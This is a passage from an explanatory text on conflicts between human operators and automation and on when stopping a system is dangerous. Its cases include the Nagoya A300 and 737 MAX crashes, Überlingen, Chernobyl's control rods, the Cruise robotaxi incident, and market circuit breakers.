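But pilots often miss information they already have. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box highlights them, according to AeroSafety World (2008). AAIB accident investigators found that in 2.5% of more than 2,300 flights, an autothrottle warning had lasted more than nine seconds, which suggests that the pilots hadn't noticed it. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that the FAA later ordered improvements to the Boeing 737's warning.

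Pilots are especially likely to miss mode changes they don't expect, according to NTSB findings reported in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). This is a serious weakness in mode displays, because the changes that confuse pilots are mostly the unexpected ones. Adding another label to a crowded screen may help little if the operator has no reason to look at it.

*Pilot autopilot interaction* proposes judging a display by whether its information lets the user do the task reliably. By that standard, the word HOLD was inadequate for the Asiana trainee, who could have read it and still believed that the autothrottle would maintain the speed. A message such as "no speed control" would have described the consequence directly.

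Operators can also get information by touch. On the 777, the thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the thrust. Albright believes the trainee's hand was not on them during the approach, and that a pilot who kept a hand there would have noticed they were at idle.

An alert can also warn of the danger itself, whatever mode has caused it. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruise. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to have specialists develop requirements for alerts that suit the phase of flight. During an approach, such an alert might account for the aircraft's speed, its height and the time the engines need to respond.

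On the Asiana flight, the instructor pushed the levers forward about four seconds after the alert. If the alert had sounded five seconds earlier and the instructor had reacted just as fast, the thrust would have come about 12 seconds before impact, probably just in time. But a more sensitive alert would also sound during more safe approaches, and pilots might learn to ignore it.

The NTSB also asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle and a review of how its automation controls airspeed. Asiana proposed having the autothrottle maintain speed in HOLD, which would have meant pilots didn't need to remember the exception. However, automation that resumes control after an override can be dangerous too. On the 737 in Sarter and Woods's study, a pilot rejecting a take-off at 40 knots needed the levers to stay back, but the autothrottle would have pushed them forward.

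## Human and machine acting against each other

On the Asiana flight, the automation gave way when the pilot pulled the levers back. In a *control conflict*, the automation keeps acting, and human and machine control the same system at the same time towards different goals. Mode confusion often leads to such a conflict, because a person who doesn't know the machine is still working towards a goal has no reason to switch it off.

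Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, divide authority over a control into three levels. *Access* lets a person or machine use the control when it is free, *pre-emptability* lets them take it from the other side, and a *control guarantee* prevents the other side from taking it back. If both sides have pre-emptability, they can take the control from each other indefinitely. This can easily happen with an override if its designers let the person take over at any time but also let the machine resume a few seconds later.

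In some control conflicts, the human and the machine act on the same control, as when a pilot pulls on a column that the autopilot is holding still. In others, they use different controls with opposing effects, as when a driver presses the accelerator while the car applies the brakes. A human and a machine can also give opposite orders to the same person, who then has to follow one and disobey the other. This stretches the definition of a control conflict a little, since neither of those giving the orders touches the controls.

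People can usually feel a machine resisting them on a shared control. When the controls are separate, the only sign of conflict may be an indicator nobody is looking at. Contradictory orders are easier to notice, but the person may have only seconds to choose between them.

### How opposing inputs build up

Suppose an autopilot is gradually raising an aircraft's nose while the pilot pushes it down. If *m* is the effect of the machine's input and *h* the effect of the human's, the aircraft responds only to the difference:

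net effect = *m* − *h*

As long as the pilot pushes a little harder each time the autopilot adds a little more, their opposing inputs nearly cancel. The aircraft flies level and its height and attitude readings look normal, although both inputs are growing.

The balance fails when one side reaches its limit or lets go. Suppose the autopilot adds one unit of nose-up effect per second and the pilot can supply at most ten units of nose-down effect. The pilot can keep the aircraft level for ten seconds. After 15 seconds, the nose is rising under a net effect of five units, even though the pilot is pushing as hard as the controls allow. If the pilot instead relaxes after eight seconds, the autopilot's eight units of nose-up effect are suddenly unopposed.

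The effect of switching off the automation depends on what happens to its input. If the machine's control stays where it was, the pilot still has to hold eight units of opposing input until somebody moves that control back. If the machine's input vanishes, the pilot's eight units are suddenly unopposed and push the aircraft sharply the other way.

After a Japan Airlines MD-11 pitched violently in 1997, Japanese investigators concluded that the captain had pulled on the control wheel to limit the airspeed, which disrupted the autopilot and caused a sharp nose-up motion. ALPA Japan, a pilots' union, disputes that finding in *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014), so the case is weak evidence for this mechanism.

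### China Airlines Flight 140

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 with 271 people aboard was approaching Nagoya, Japan, in good weather. The first officer was flying by hand and accidentally triggered the go lever, just below the thrust lever knobs. This lever selects go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb away, but the crew still wanted to land.

An A300 has two ways of raising or lowering its nose. The pilots' column moves the elevators, which are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a larger tail surface. The pilots or the autopilot can also trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer. A degree of stabilizer movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement.

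Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996), in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5*, reconstructed the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 | The first officer triggers the go lever at about 1,070 feet, and thrust increases |
| 87 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode while the first officer is pushing the column |
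| 85 | The stabilizer starts to move from 5.3 degrees nose-up |
| 82 | The captain tells the first officer to push the nose down |
| 68 | The stabilizer reaches 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, with the elevators 8.5 degrees nose-down |
| 56 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots at about 700 feet |
| 54 | The first officer reports still being unable to push the nose down |
| 48 | An automatic protection against stalling increases thrust, which raises the nose further |
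| 42 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward |
| 34 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust to climb |
| 19 | The nose points 53 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft has stalled |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway |

The crash killed 264 people. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* presents it as an example of the harm that conflicting goals between crew and automation can cause.

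The first officer's pushing seemed to work at first. The aircraft levelled off and then, as the first officer also reduced thrust, began to descend towards its normal path. The captain could see the runway and was probably judging the approach by looking outside. Meanwhile the stabilizer moved seven degrees in about 17 seconds. The first officer, who alone could feel how hard the column was pushing back, didn't mention it until after disconnecting the autopilots.

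The first officer also seems to have pressed the trim switch three times, apparently to relieve that force. The switch moves the stabilizer in manual flight but does nothing while an autopilot is engaged.

Disconnecting the autopilots ended the conflict with 56 seconds left, but the stabilizer stayed at 12.3 degrees. The crew had to trim it back, and the commission found that the captain did so only intermittently and probably never realized the stabilizer's position. The stall protection made recovery harder because the thrust it added, as designed, helped raise the nose of the badly trimmed aircraft by another 9.5 degrees.

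### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms on the A300's control column would have disconnected the autopilot, but not in go-around mode or during the final part of an automatic landing. The designers presumably wanted to prevent an accidental nudge from switching off the autopilot near the ground.

In go-around mode, pushing hard on the control column overrode only the autopilot's control of the elevators, and only while the push lasted. The autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and moved it to return the aircraft to the climb. The harder the first officer pushed, the further the aircraft moved from the autopilot's target path, and the more nose-up trim the autopilot applied.

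The flight manual described this partial override as a way to regain control from a faulty autopilot, but warned pilots not to push against an autopilot that was working normally. The commission thought pilots could read this as both recommending and prohibiting the override. The manual gave no criterion for telling whether the autopilot was faulty.

Other experience may have misled the crew. On the A300, pilots could press on the column to help the autopilot capture the approach beam, so the crew may have believed that they could overpower the autopilot throughout an approach. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s and may have expected the A300 to behave like them.

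An alarm could have alerted the pilots to the conflict. The A300-600's designers originally included a sound that played whenever the stabilizer moved, whether a pilot or the autopilot had commanded it. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during the last moments of automatic landings, but Airbus disabled it whenever an autopilot was engaged. That left the pilots, in a dark cockpit, with a position indicator and two turning wheels with white stripes on the console between them.

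### The modification that was waiting for a repair

Pilots had fought Airbus autopilots in similar incidents in March 1985, at Helsinki in January 1989 and at Moscow in February 1991. Each time, the crew was left with a badly trimmed aircraft and had to cope with rapid changes in attitude before they had time to understand the cause. Airbus introduced the 15-kilogram disconnect after the 1985 incident, but not for go-around mode, which was involved in the next two incidents.

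In June 1993 Airbus issued a bulletin for a modification that extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the modification as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines judged that it wasn't urgent and planned to modify each flight control computer the next time it went for repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, so this may have seemed a reasonable plan, but it sent none between the bulletin and the crash.

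The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim, and the heights support this. The first officer disconnected the autopilots at about 700 feet on the altimeter, roughly 560 feet above the ground, so the whole conflict took place above the 400-foot limit.

The repair centre in Singapore began offering the modification only in December 1993, so the airline's delay was shorter than it appears from the dates. Even so, once Taiwan's authorities ordered the work a week after the crash, China Airlines finished it in about four months. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also criticised Airbus for not making the modification mandatory and the French authorities for not promptly ordering it.

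Even after the modification, if a crew pushed against the autopilot during a go-around below 400 feet, the stabilizer could move against them as it had at Nagoya. The NTSB therefore recommended that a specified force on the controls disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode. That would remove an exception pilots have to remember, though it would also make accidental disconnections near the ground more likely.

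### Repeated conflict on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta had a faulty sensor of this type. The pilots could stop MCAS by trimming the nose up with electric switches, but only temporarily (Fortune, 2018). AirInsight reported that MCAS activated 26 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

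A pilot in this position has to undo each activation completely. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2. Each round leaves half a degree of nose-down trim, and after five rounds the total equals one full uncorrected activation. Fortune's account of the flight data fits this pattern. The aircraft stayed stable until roughly the last 30 seconds, when the pilots appeared to counter the trim less strongly, and it then fell about 5,000 feet in 20 seconds.

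In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the repeated commands as a safety issue separate from the reliance on a single sensor. Boeing had not considered repeated activation in its simulator tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A test with only one activation could make the pilots' override look adequate, because one correction would have been enough.

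The crew could also have turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. A different crew had done so when MCAS activated on the same aircraft the night before, and landed safely, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the switches gave the pilots a control guarantee that their trim corrections did not.

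On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the cutout switches. When MCAS next commanded nose-down trim, the stabilizer didn't move, but it was already tilted nose-down and the pilots needed electric trim to bring it back. On earlier 737s, pilots could cut off the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. On the MAX, either switch disabled both, according to the encyclopedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*.

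The remaining method was to turn a wheel by hand, which the first officer tried and found too heavy. Pulling on the column took a force of 36 to 50 kilograms, and the nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on shortly before the crash. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

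As at Nagoya, disconnecting the automation left its last input in place, so the pilots needed to trim the nose up electrically before cutting power to the electric trim. The NTSB argued that a crew following Boeing's procedure as described would have done this, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The engines had also stayed at take-off thrust, and higher speed makes the trim wheel harder to turn.

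That argument explains how the crew could have saved the aircraft, but not whether designers could count on pilots to do it. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews in both accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The crews faced several alarms at once, and in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) the NTSB asked the FAA to address the effect of such alarms. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly for the same event.

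### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and warns of possible collisions. When both aircraft have it, the units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

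A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered them to climb and ordered the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot said that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS orders, repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended until they collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

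Neither order was dangerous by itself. The outcome depended on what the other crew did:

| | The 757 descends, as TCAS orders | The 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **The Tupolev climbs, as TCAS orders** | The aircraft separate | The aircraft separate |
| **The Tupolev descends, as the controller orders** | Both descend and may collide | The aircraft separate |

The controller's plan could have worked if the 757 had stayed level, and the TCAS plan could have worked if both crews had followed it. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A rule that all crews follow the same source when the two conflict therefore helps, even if that source is occasionally wrong.

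German investigators found that in 2002 the international and national instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. Since 2003, international procedures have told pilots to follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's manoeuvre until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

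TCAS is the better choice in the final seconds because it coordinates its instructions between the aircraft, while a controller may not know what those instructions are. But this coordination fails if one crew disobeys, as happened at Überlingen. The version in use then could sometimes reverse an instruction, for instance from descend to climb, but it could fail to do so when the aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

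A later version, TCAS 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its order. If one isn't, the system can reverse the order to the crew that is complying, so that the aircraft move apart. European rules required large aircraft to carry version 7.1 by December 2015. The rule that crews must obey TCAS makes contradictory manoeuvres less likely, and the new logic helps when a crew breaks that rule or can't follow it.

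### Fighting a robot for the joystick

A control conflict may also make people worse at noticing its cause. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, tested this with 13 operators who sat in a closed room and controlled a real wheeled robot outdoors. All were staff of a French aerospace institute with experience operating robots.

Each mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area, and the operator then took over with a joystick to read short messages on the two sides of a target. During this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, which made the robot start driving back to base. The operator could take back control by moving the joystick, but the robot set off for base again each time they released it.

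The operators had the information they needed to understand the robot's behaviour. In training, the researchers had told them to let the robot return immediately if its battery ran low, and had them practise this once. During the mission, the battery icon turned orange with a written warning, the mode display flashed "Supervised", and the mission display changed to "Back to base".

Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to read the target. They were surprised by the robot's behaviour, but said they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. Eye tracking supported their account, since none of the nine looked at the battery icon in the 50 seconds available. The other four looked at it and let the robot go.

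| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 17 beats per minute | 3 beats per minute |

Dehais and colleagues interpret this as *attentional tunnelling*, in which a person focuses on one source of information and neglects others that matter. Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change causes a conflict, the conflict narrows the operator's attention, and the operator misses the information that would explain the change. The Nagoya crew's persistence with the landing seems similar, although nobody measured where those pilots were looking.

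The experiment shows more clearly that operators persisted than that the conflict caused them to. With only 13 people, the true share who would persist could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost 90%. The researchers grouped people by what they did, so we would expect those who spotted the warning to have looked at more of the screen. These four had also looked around more and had lower heart rates earlier in the mission, which suggests that individual differences played a part. The nine who persisted had been spending more and more time on the video before the conflict began. No comparison group had a low battery without a conflict, so absorption in a demanding task could explain much of the result.

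In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested a remedy in the same scenario. They randomly assigned 23 people to an ordinary screen or one that interrupted them. When the battery ran low, the interrupting screen removed the video for one second, then showed an explanation in its place for three. The video then returned with the explanation over it for another three seconds, and the robot stood still throughout the sequence.

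With the ordinary screen, 8 of 12 people persisted. With the interruption, all 11 noticed the low battery and 10 let the robot return. The other person understood the warning but thought there was enough power left to finish. Because people were randomly assigned, this is much stronger evidence than the comparison between the nine and the four, but it can't separate the effects of removing the video, explaining the robot's behaviour and pausing the struggle. Dehais and colleagues recommend the technique only as a last resort, because even a brief loss of the picture could be dangerous in a vehicle that keeps moving.

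## When stopping is itself dangerous

The robot in Dehais and colleagues' experiments could safely stand still outdoors while its operator read a message. But an airliner in flight can't stand still, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

### What makes a state safe

Whether a system is in a safe state, where people can leave it without further harm, depends on its surroundings and on how long it will stay there. If *T* is the time until someone can take charge, a state *x* in surroundings *e* is safe when

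expected harm (*x*, *e*, *T*) ≤ the harm people are prepared to accept

A lift stuck between floors is safe for half an hour but not for three days. A car can stand in a driveway for months but may be unsafe within ten seconds if it stops in a motorway lane at night.

A stop can also do harm before the machine reaches its safe state. The expected harm of stopping, written S(t) for rejected take-offs, therefore has two parts:

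S = harm on the way to the stopped state + harm after reaching it

Losing power does not always make a machine safe, though designers often try to ensure that it does. Electricity holds a lift's brakes open, so springs close them if the power fails, but a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load. A nuclear reactor needs power for its cooling pumps even after its chain reaction ends, because decaying material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the previous output. For a reactor that had been producing 3,200 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 190 megawatts.

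Engineers of self-driving vehicles use another term, *minimal risk condition*. The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car with failing steering may meet that definition by stopping in a traffic lane, which is better than driving on but hardly a safe state. Some of the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's blackout obstructed other traffic.

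### The shutdown at Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, staff at reactor 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps after the plant lost its outside electricity supply. The test ended with an emergency shutdown and the destruction of the reactor. The fullest official account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7. In it, the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 report, which had relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators almost entirely.

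*Reactivity* describes whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite sustained the reaction, while the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons that drive it. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power could rise and boil more water.

Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the absorber reduced the reaction at the top, but the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity in the lower core rose. At the rods' speed of 0.4 metres per second, the graphite would have taken about three seconds to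 replace the water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

The effect of the shutdown therefore depended on where the rods started. Operators measured the absorption still available in the core as an equivalent number of rods, and the plant's lower limit was 15. Soviet calculations made after the accident show how much this number mattered:

| Equivalent rods in the core | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
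|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly reduces reactivity |
| About 15 | Reduces it only weakly in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increases it for the first eight seconds |

Just before the test, the figure was about 8. The operators probably didn't know this. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process its measurements. Specialists obtained the value of 8 only after the accident.

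| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power falls from about 500 megawatts to 30 during a change of control system |
| 01:03 | Power settles at 200 megawatts, well below the 700 planned for the test |
| 01:23:04 | Valves cut off steam to the turbine, and four of the eight main pumps begin to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button, and the rods start to descend |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms indicate that power is high and rising fast |
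| 01:23:49 | A pressure alarm indicates a ruptured fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The operating log records severe shocks, and the rods have stopped short of the bottom |

The operators had raised so many rods because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up at low power and was slowing the reaction. After they pressed the button, total power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, according to later calculations. Fuel channels then burst, which shifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down, so the shutdown could not finish.

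A Soviet commission, whose 1991 findings the IAEA reprinted, could not establish why the operator pressed the button. It found nothing in the earlier readings that required intervention. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the foreman told the operator to press it.

The commission thought that an emergency shutdown would probably have damaged the core from about 00:30 onwards, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, the reactor ran fairly steadily for nearly an hour while its main means of stopping was dangerous. The 1986 report had assumed that an automatic shutdown, which the staff had blocked, "would have saved the reactor". INSAG-7 withdrew that claim because the blocked shutdown would have used the same rods and might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

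### How far the rods were to blame

Experts have disagreed about what started the power surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view in which the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water started it by causing boiling at the bottom of the core, and another in which the descending rods started it. The commission took the second view and called pressing the button the initiating event. The IAEA's advisers judged the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but doubted that anyone would ever know for certain.

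The surviving records support the rod explanation. Moscow's Kurchatov Institute compared 13 proposed explanations with the recorded data and found that only the rod effect was consistent with the data. The commission also found no rise in power during the test before the button was pressed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the theory that boiling began early at the bottom of the core rested on a false assumption. Dyatlov had a personal stake in blaming the design, but the Kurchatov comparison doesn't depend on his account.

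The records have gaps, however. The main recording program did not log the reactor's power, tracked only nine of its 211 rods and stopped three times in the last hour. The two explanations also overlap, since the rods could have started the surge and boiling could have amplified it. INSAG-7 considers it enough that the defect existed and could have caused the accident. It still faults the operators for improvising changes to the test and for raising the rods so far that even well-designed rods would have acted too slowly.

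Engineers had measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up Chernobyl's reactor 4 and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer proposed limiting the number of fully raised rods, but nobody imposed the limit. The IAEA's advisers found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

After the accident, Soviet engineers replaced the rods with a design that left no column of water near the bottom of the core, and cut the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also added 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds. Extra fixed absorbers and richer fuel weakened the effect of steam on reactivity. New instruments showed the rod margin in the control room, and new rules prohibited steady operation below 700 megawatts. The advisers relied on Soviet statements for their account of these changes. The new rods made shutdown safer, while the display and the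 power limit helped keep the reactor out of states where a shutdown would work badly.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory machines raise the same problem on a smaller scale. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power:

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | The machine may coast, or a load may fall |
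| 1 | The motors brake under power, which then goes off | Braking depends on the controls still working |
| 2 | The motors brake and then keep their power | A fault could set the machine moving again |

Another standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. It allows categories 0 and 1 but not category 2, presumably because someone may have a hand inside the machine. The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks. The stop must take priority over the machine's other functions and must not interfere with any means of freeing a trapped person. Resetting the button must not restart the machine.

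Suppose a worker's sleeve catches between two heavy rollers whose surfaces move at 2 metres per second. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Without a mechanical brake, the rollers would then coast for 12 seconds and pull in another 12 metres of material, dragging in the worker's arm. With a category 1 stop, the motors halt the rollers in half a second, after half a metre. Even half a metre could cause a serious injury, so the machine also needs a guard that keeps sleeves away from the rollers.

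Category 0 works well when a strong brake closes as the power goes off. The runaway escalators described by Al-Sharif lacked one.

### Why process plants stop in sequence

Stopping everything at once in a chemical plant can be more dangerous than letting some equipment run. Perez uses the process plant as the model for a *sequenced* shutdown, in which the order of the steps matters.

To shut down a tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat, operators first stop the feed of new chemicals. They keep the stirrer and cooling running while the remaining chemicals react, then lower the pressure, and switch off the pumps last.

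Suppose instead that someone cuts all the power, which stops the cooling. The tank holds 10 tonnes of liquid that needs 2.5 kilojoules to warm one kilogram by one degree, and the reaction is producing 500 kilowatts, so the liquid starts warming at 1.2 degrees a minute. If the reaction doubles in speed with every 10 degrees, as a rough rule suggests, the first 10 degrees take six minutes, the next 10 take three and the next 10 take one and a half. Unless the chemicals run out or the tank loses heat some other way, the operators have about 12 minutes before the temperature runs away.

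A single emergency button can still work in such a plant, provided it starts the shutdown sequence and the cooling has a backup supply. Interrupting the sequence halfway may be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Stopping one unit can also push pressure or unreacted material into the next, so the sequence has to cover the whole plant.

A gradual shutdown is not always safer, though. RBMK plants supplied a large share of their grids' electricity, so the designers made the reactor's protection system respond to most faults by lowering the power in a controlled way. The Soviet commission objected that this put the electricity supply ahead of nuclear safety, the system's proper purpose.

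### A car that stopped and then pulled over

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

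| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.8 | The pedestrian lands in front of the taxi |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour, and a front wheel then runs over them |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger an immediate stop |
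| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

During the second movement, the taxi reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either, but would have noticed it and remained stopped.

The taxi stopped and pulled over without a human command, so this was not a human override, but a person's stop command could lead to the same choice between staying put and moving out of traffic. By Exponent's timings, the taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, which is too short for a remote operator to react. An operator who was already watching and had a working stop button might still have shortened the dragging.

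Cruise's software chose its response partly by where an impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the sensors used to locate the impact detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

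The final stop came from a different part of the system. Cruise ranked faults by how much driving ability the car retained. A car with moderate faults would pull over, one with more serious faults would slow gradually and avoid places such as intersections, and one that had lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. A car with milder faults would therefore travel further before stopping. The taxi stopped only once one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', not because it had identified a person underneath.

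Pulling over after a collision often makes sense, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause a second crash. If *p* is the probability that someone is under the car or directly in front of it, staying put is better when

*p* × (harm of driving over or dragging a person) > harm of blocking the lane

If dragging a person is a thousand times as harmful as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, staying put is better once *p* exceeds 0.1%. The ratio is invented, but *p* is far higher than 0.1% after a collision with a pedestrian. Blocking a lane is more harmful on a fast motorway, so the threshold is higher there.

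Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" in certain cases, such as after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to show officials the full video, but that connection problems probably disrupted it and staff never pointed out the dragging to the state's regulator. Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

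### What vehicle rules require of a safe stop

UN Regulation No. 157, the source of the ten-second rule, covers how a car should stop in more detail than where it should stop. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car must switch on its hazard lights and slow down in its lane until it stops or the driver takes over. It may change lanes only if doing so reduces the risk to its occupants and other road users.

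European Union rules for fully automated vehicles define the minimal risk condition much as SAE does, as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. California's rules at the time of the Cruise collision defined it as a low-risk operating condition that a car resorts to when its automation fails. These definitions suit a car that can no longer drive properly, but they give little guidance for a working car that has just hit someone, when the greatest danger may be the car's own next movement rather than another crash.

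### Testing a stop in every state

Designers can test any stop function by asking in which states stopping would do more harm than continuing. For each state, they compare the two parts of S with the expected harm of continuing.

| Stop | Works well when | Makes things worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting all of an old RBMK's rods | About 30 rods' worth of absorption is in the core | Only about 7 rods' worth is |
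| Cutting an escalator's motor | The brake can hold the load | The brake is weak and a crowd is going down |
| Cutting all power to a chemical plant | The tanks are empty | A reaction still needs cooling |
| Pulling a car over | The road beside it is clear | Someone is under the car |

For each state in the last column, designers can change the stop, provide a different one or keep the machine from entering that state. If the machine can still enter it, the operator needs to know when that has happened. The Chernobyl operators did not know. If neither the operator nor the machine can tell which state the machine is in, the comparison has to include each possible state, weighted by its probability, as with the pedestrian who might be under the car.

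Designers shouldn't drop a state from the test just because it is rare in normal operation. People press emergency stops mostly when something has already gone wrong, so unusual states are much more common at those moments.

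## Halting markets and trading algorithms

On a stock exchange, people can stop a single order, one firm's trading algorithm, trading in one security, or trading in the whole market.

| What stops | Who can stop it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| One order | The trader or program that sent it | Under a thousandth of a second for a fast program, seconds for a person |
| One firm's algorithm | The firm, and often its broker or the exchange | Before the next order if the limit is automatic, but possibly much later if staff have to find the fault |
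| One security | The exchange or a regulator, often through an automatic trigger | In the United States, after 15 seconds stuck at a price limit |
| The whole market | The exchange, at published thresholds | Immediately in the United States, after one minute beyond the threshold in South Korea |

Officials can pause a security on their own judgement, for instance before a company announces important news. In a crash, prices usually move too fast for that, so exchanges rely on *circuit breakers*, which pause trading automatically at a threshold that officials chose beforehand. Like V1, the threshold lets people make the decision at a calmer time. At 9:34:46 on November 23, 2026, less than five minutes after the market opened, a single-stock circuit breaker stopped trading in a Toronto fund that bets against the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CIRO's *Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization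 Trading Halt* (2026).

Officials can halt a whole market without knowing which program is causing the problem. But the halt locks out many people who have done nothing wrong and may urgently need to trade.

### Cancelling one order

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. Trading firms keep many of these offers open and try to withdraw them when news changes what the shares are worth. Suppose a firm is offering shares at £10.00 when the price elsewhere jumps to £10.05. The firm sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms rush to buy at the old price.

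A cancellation is only a request until the exchange processes it. A gateway checks the message, a sequencer puts the messages from all the gateways into one queue, and a matching engine processes them one at a time. If somebody's purchase is ahead of the cancellation in the queue, the firm sells its shares at £10.00 and gets a reply that it was too late to cancel. The order's commit point is the moment the engine matches it with the purchase, which the firm can't predict.

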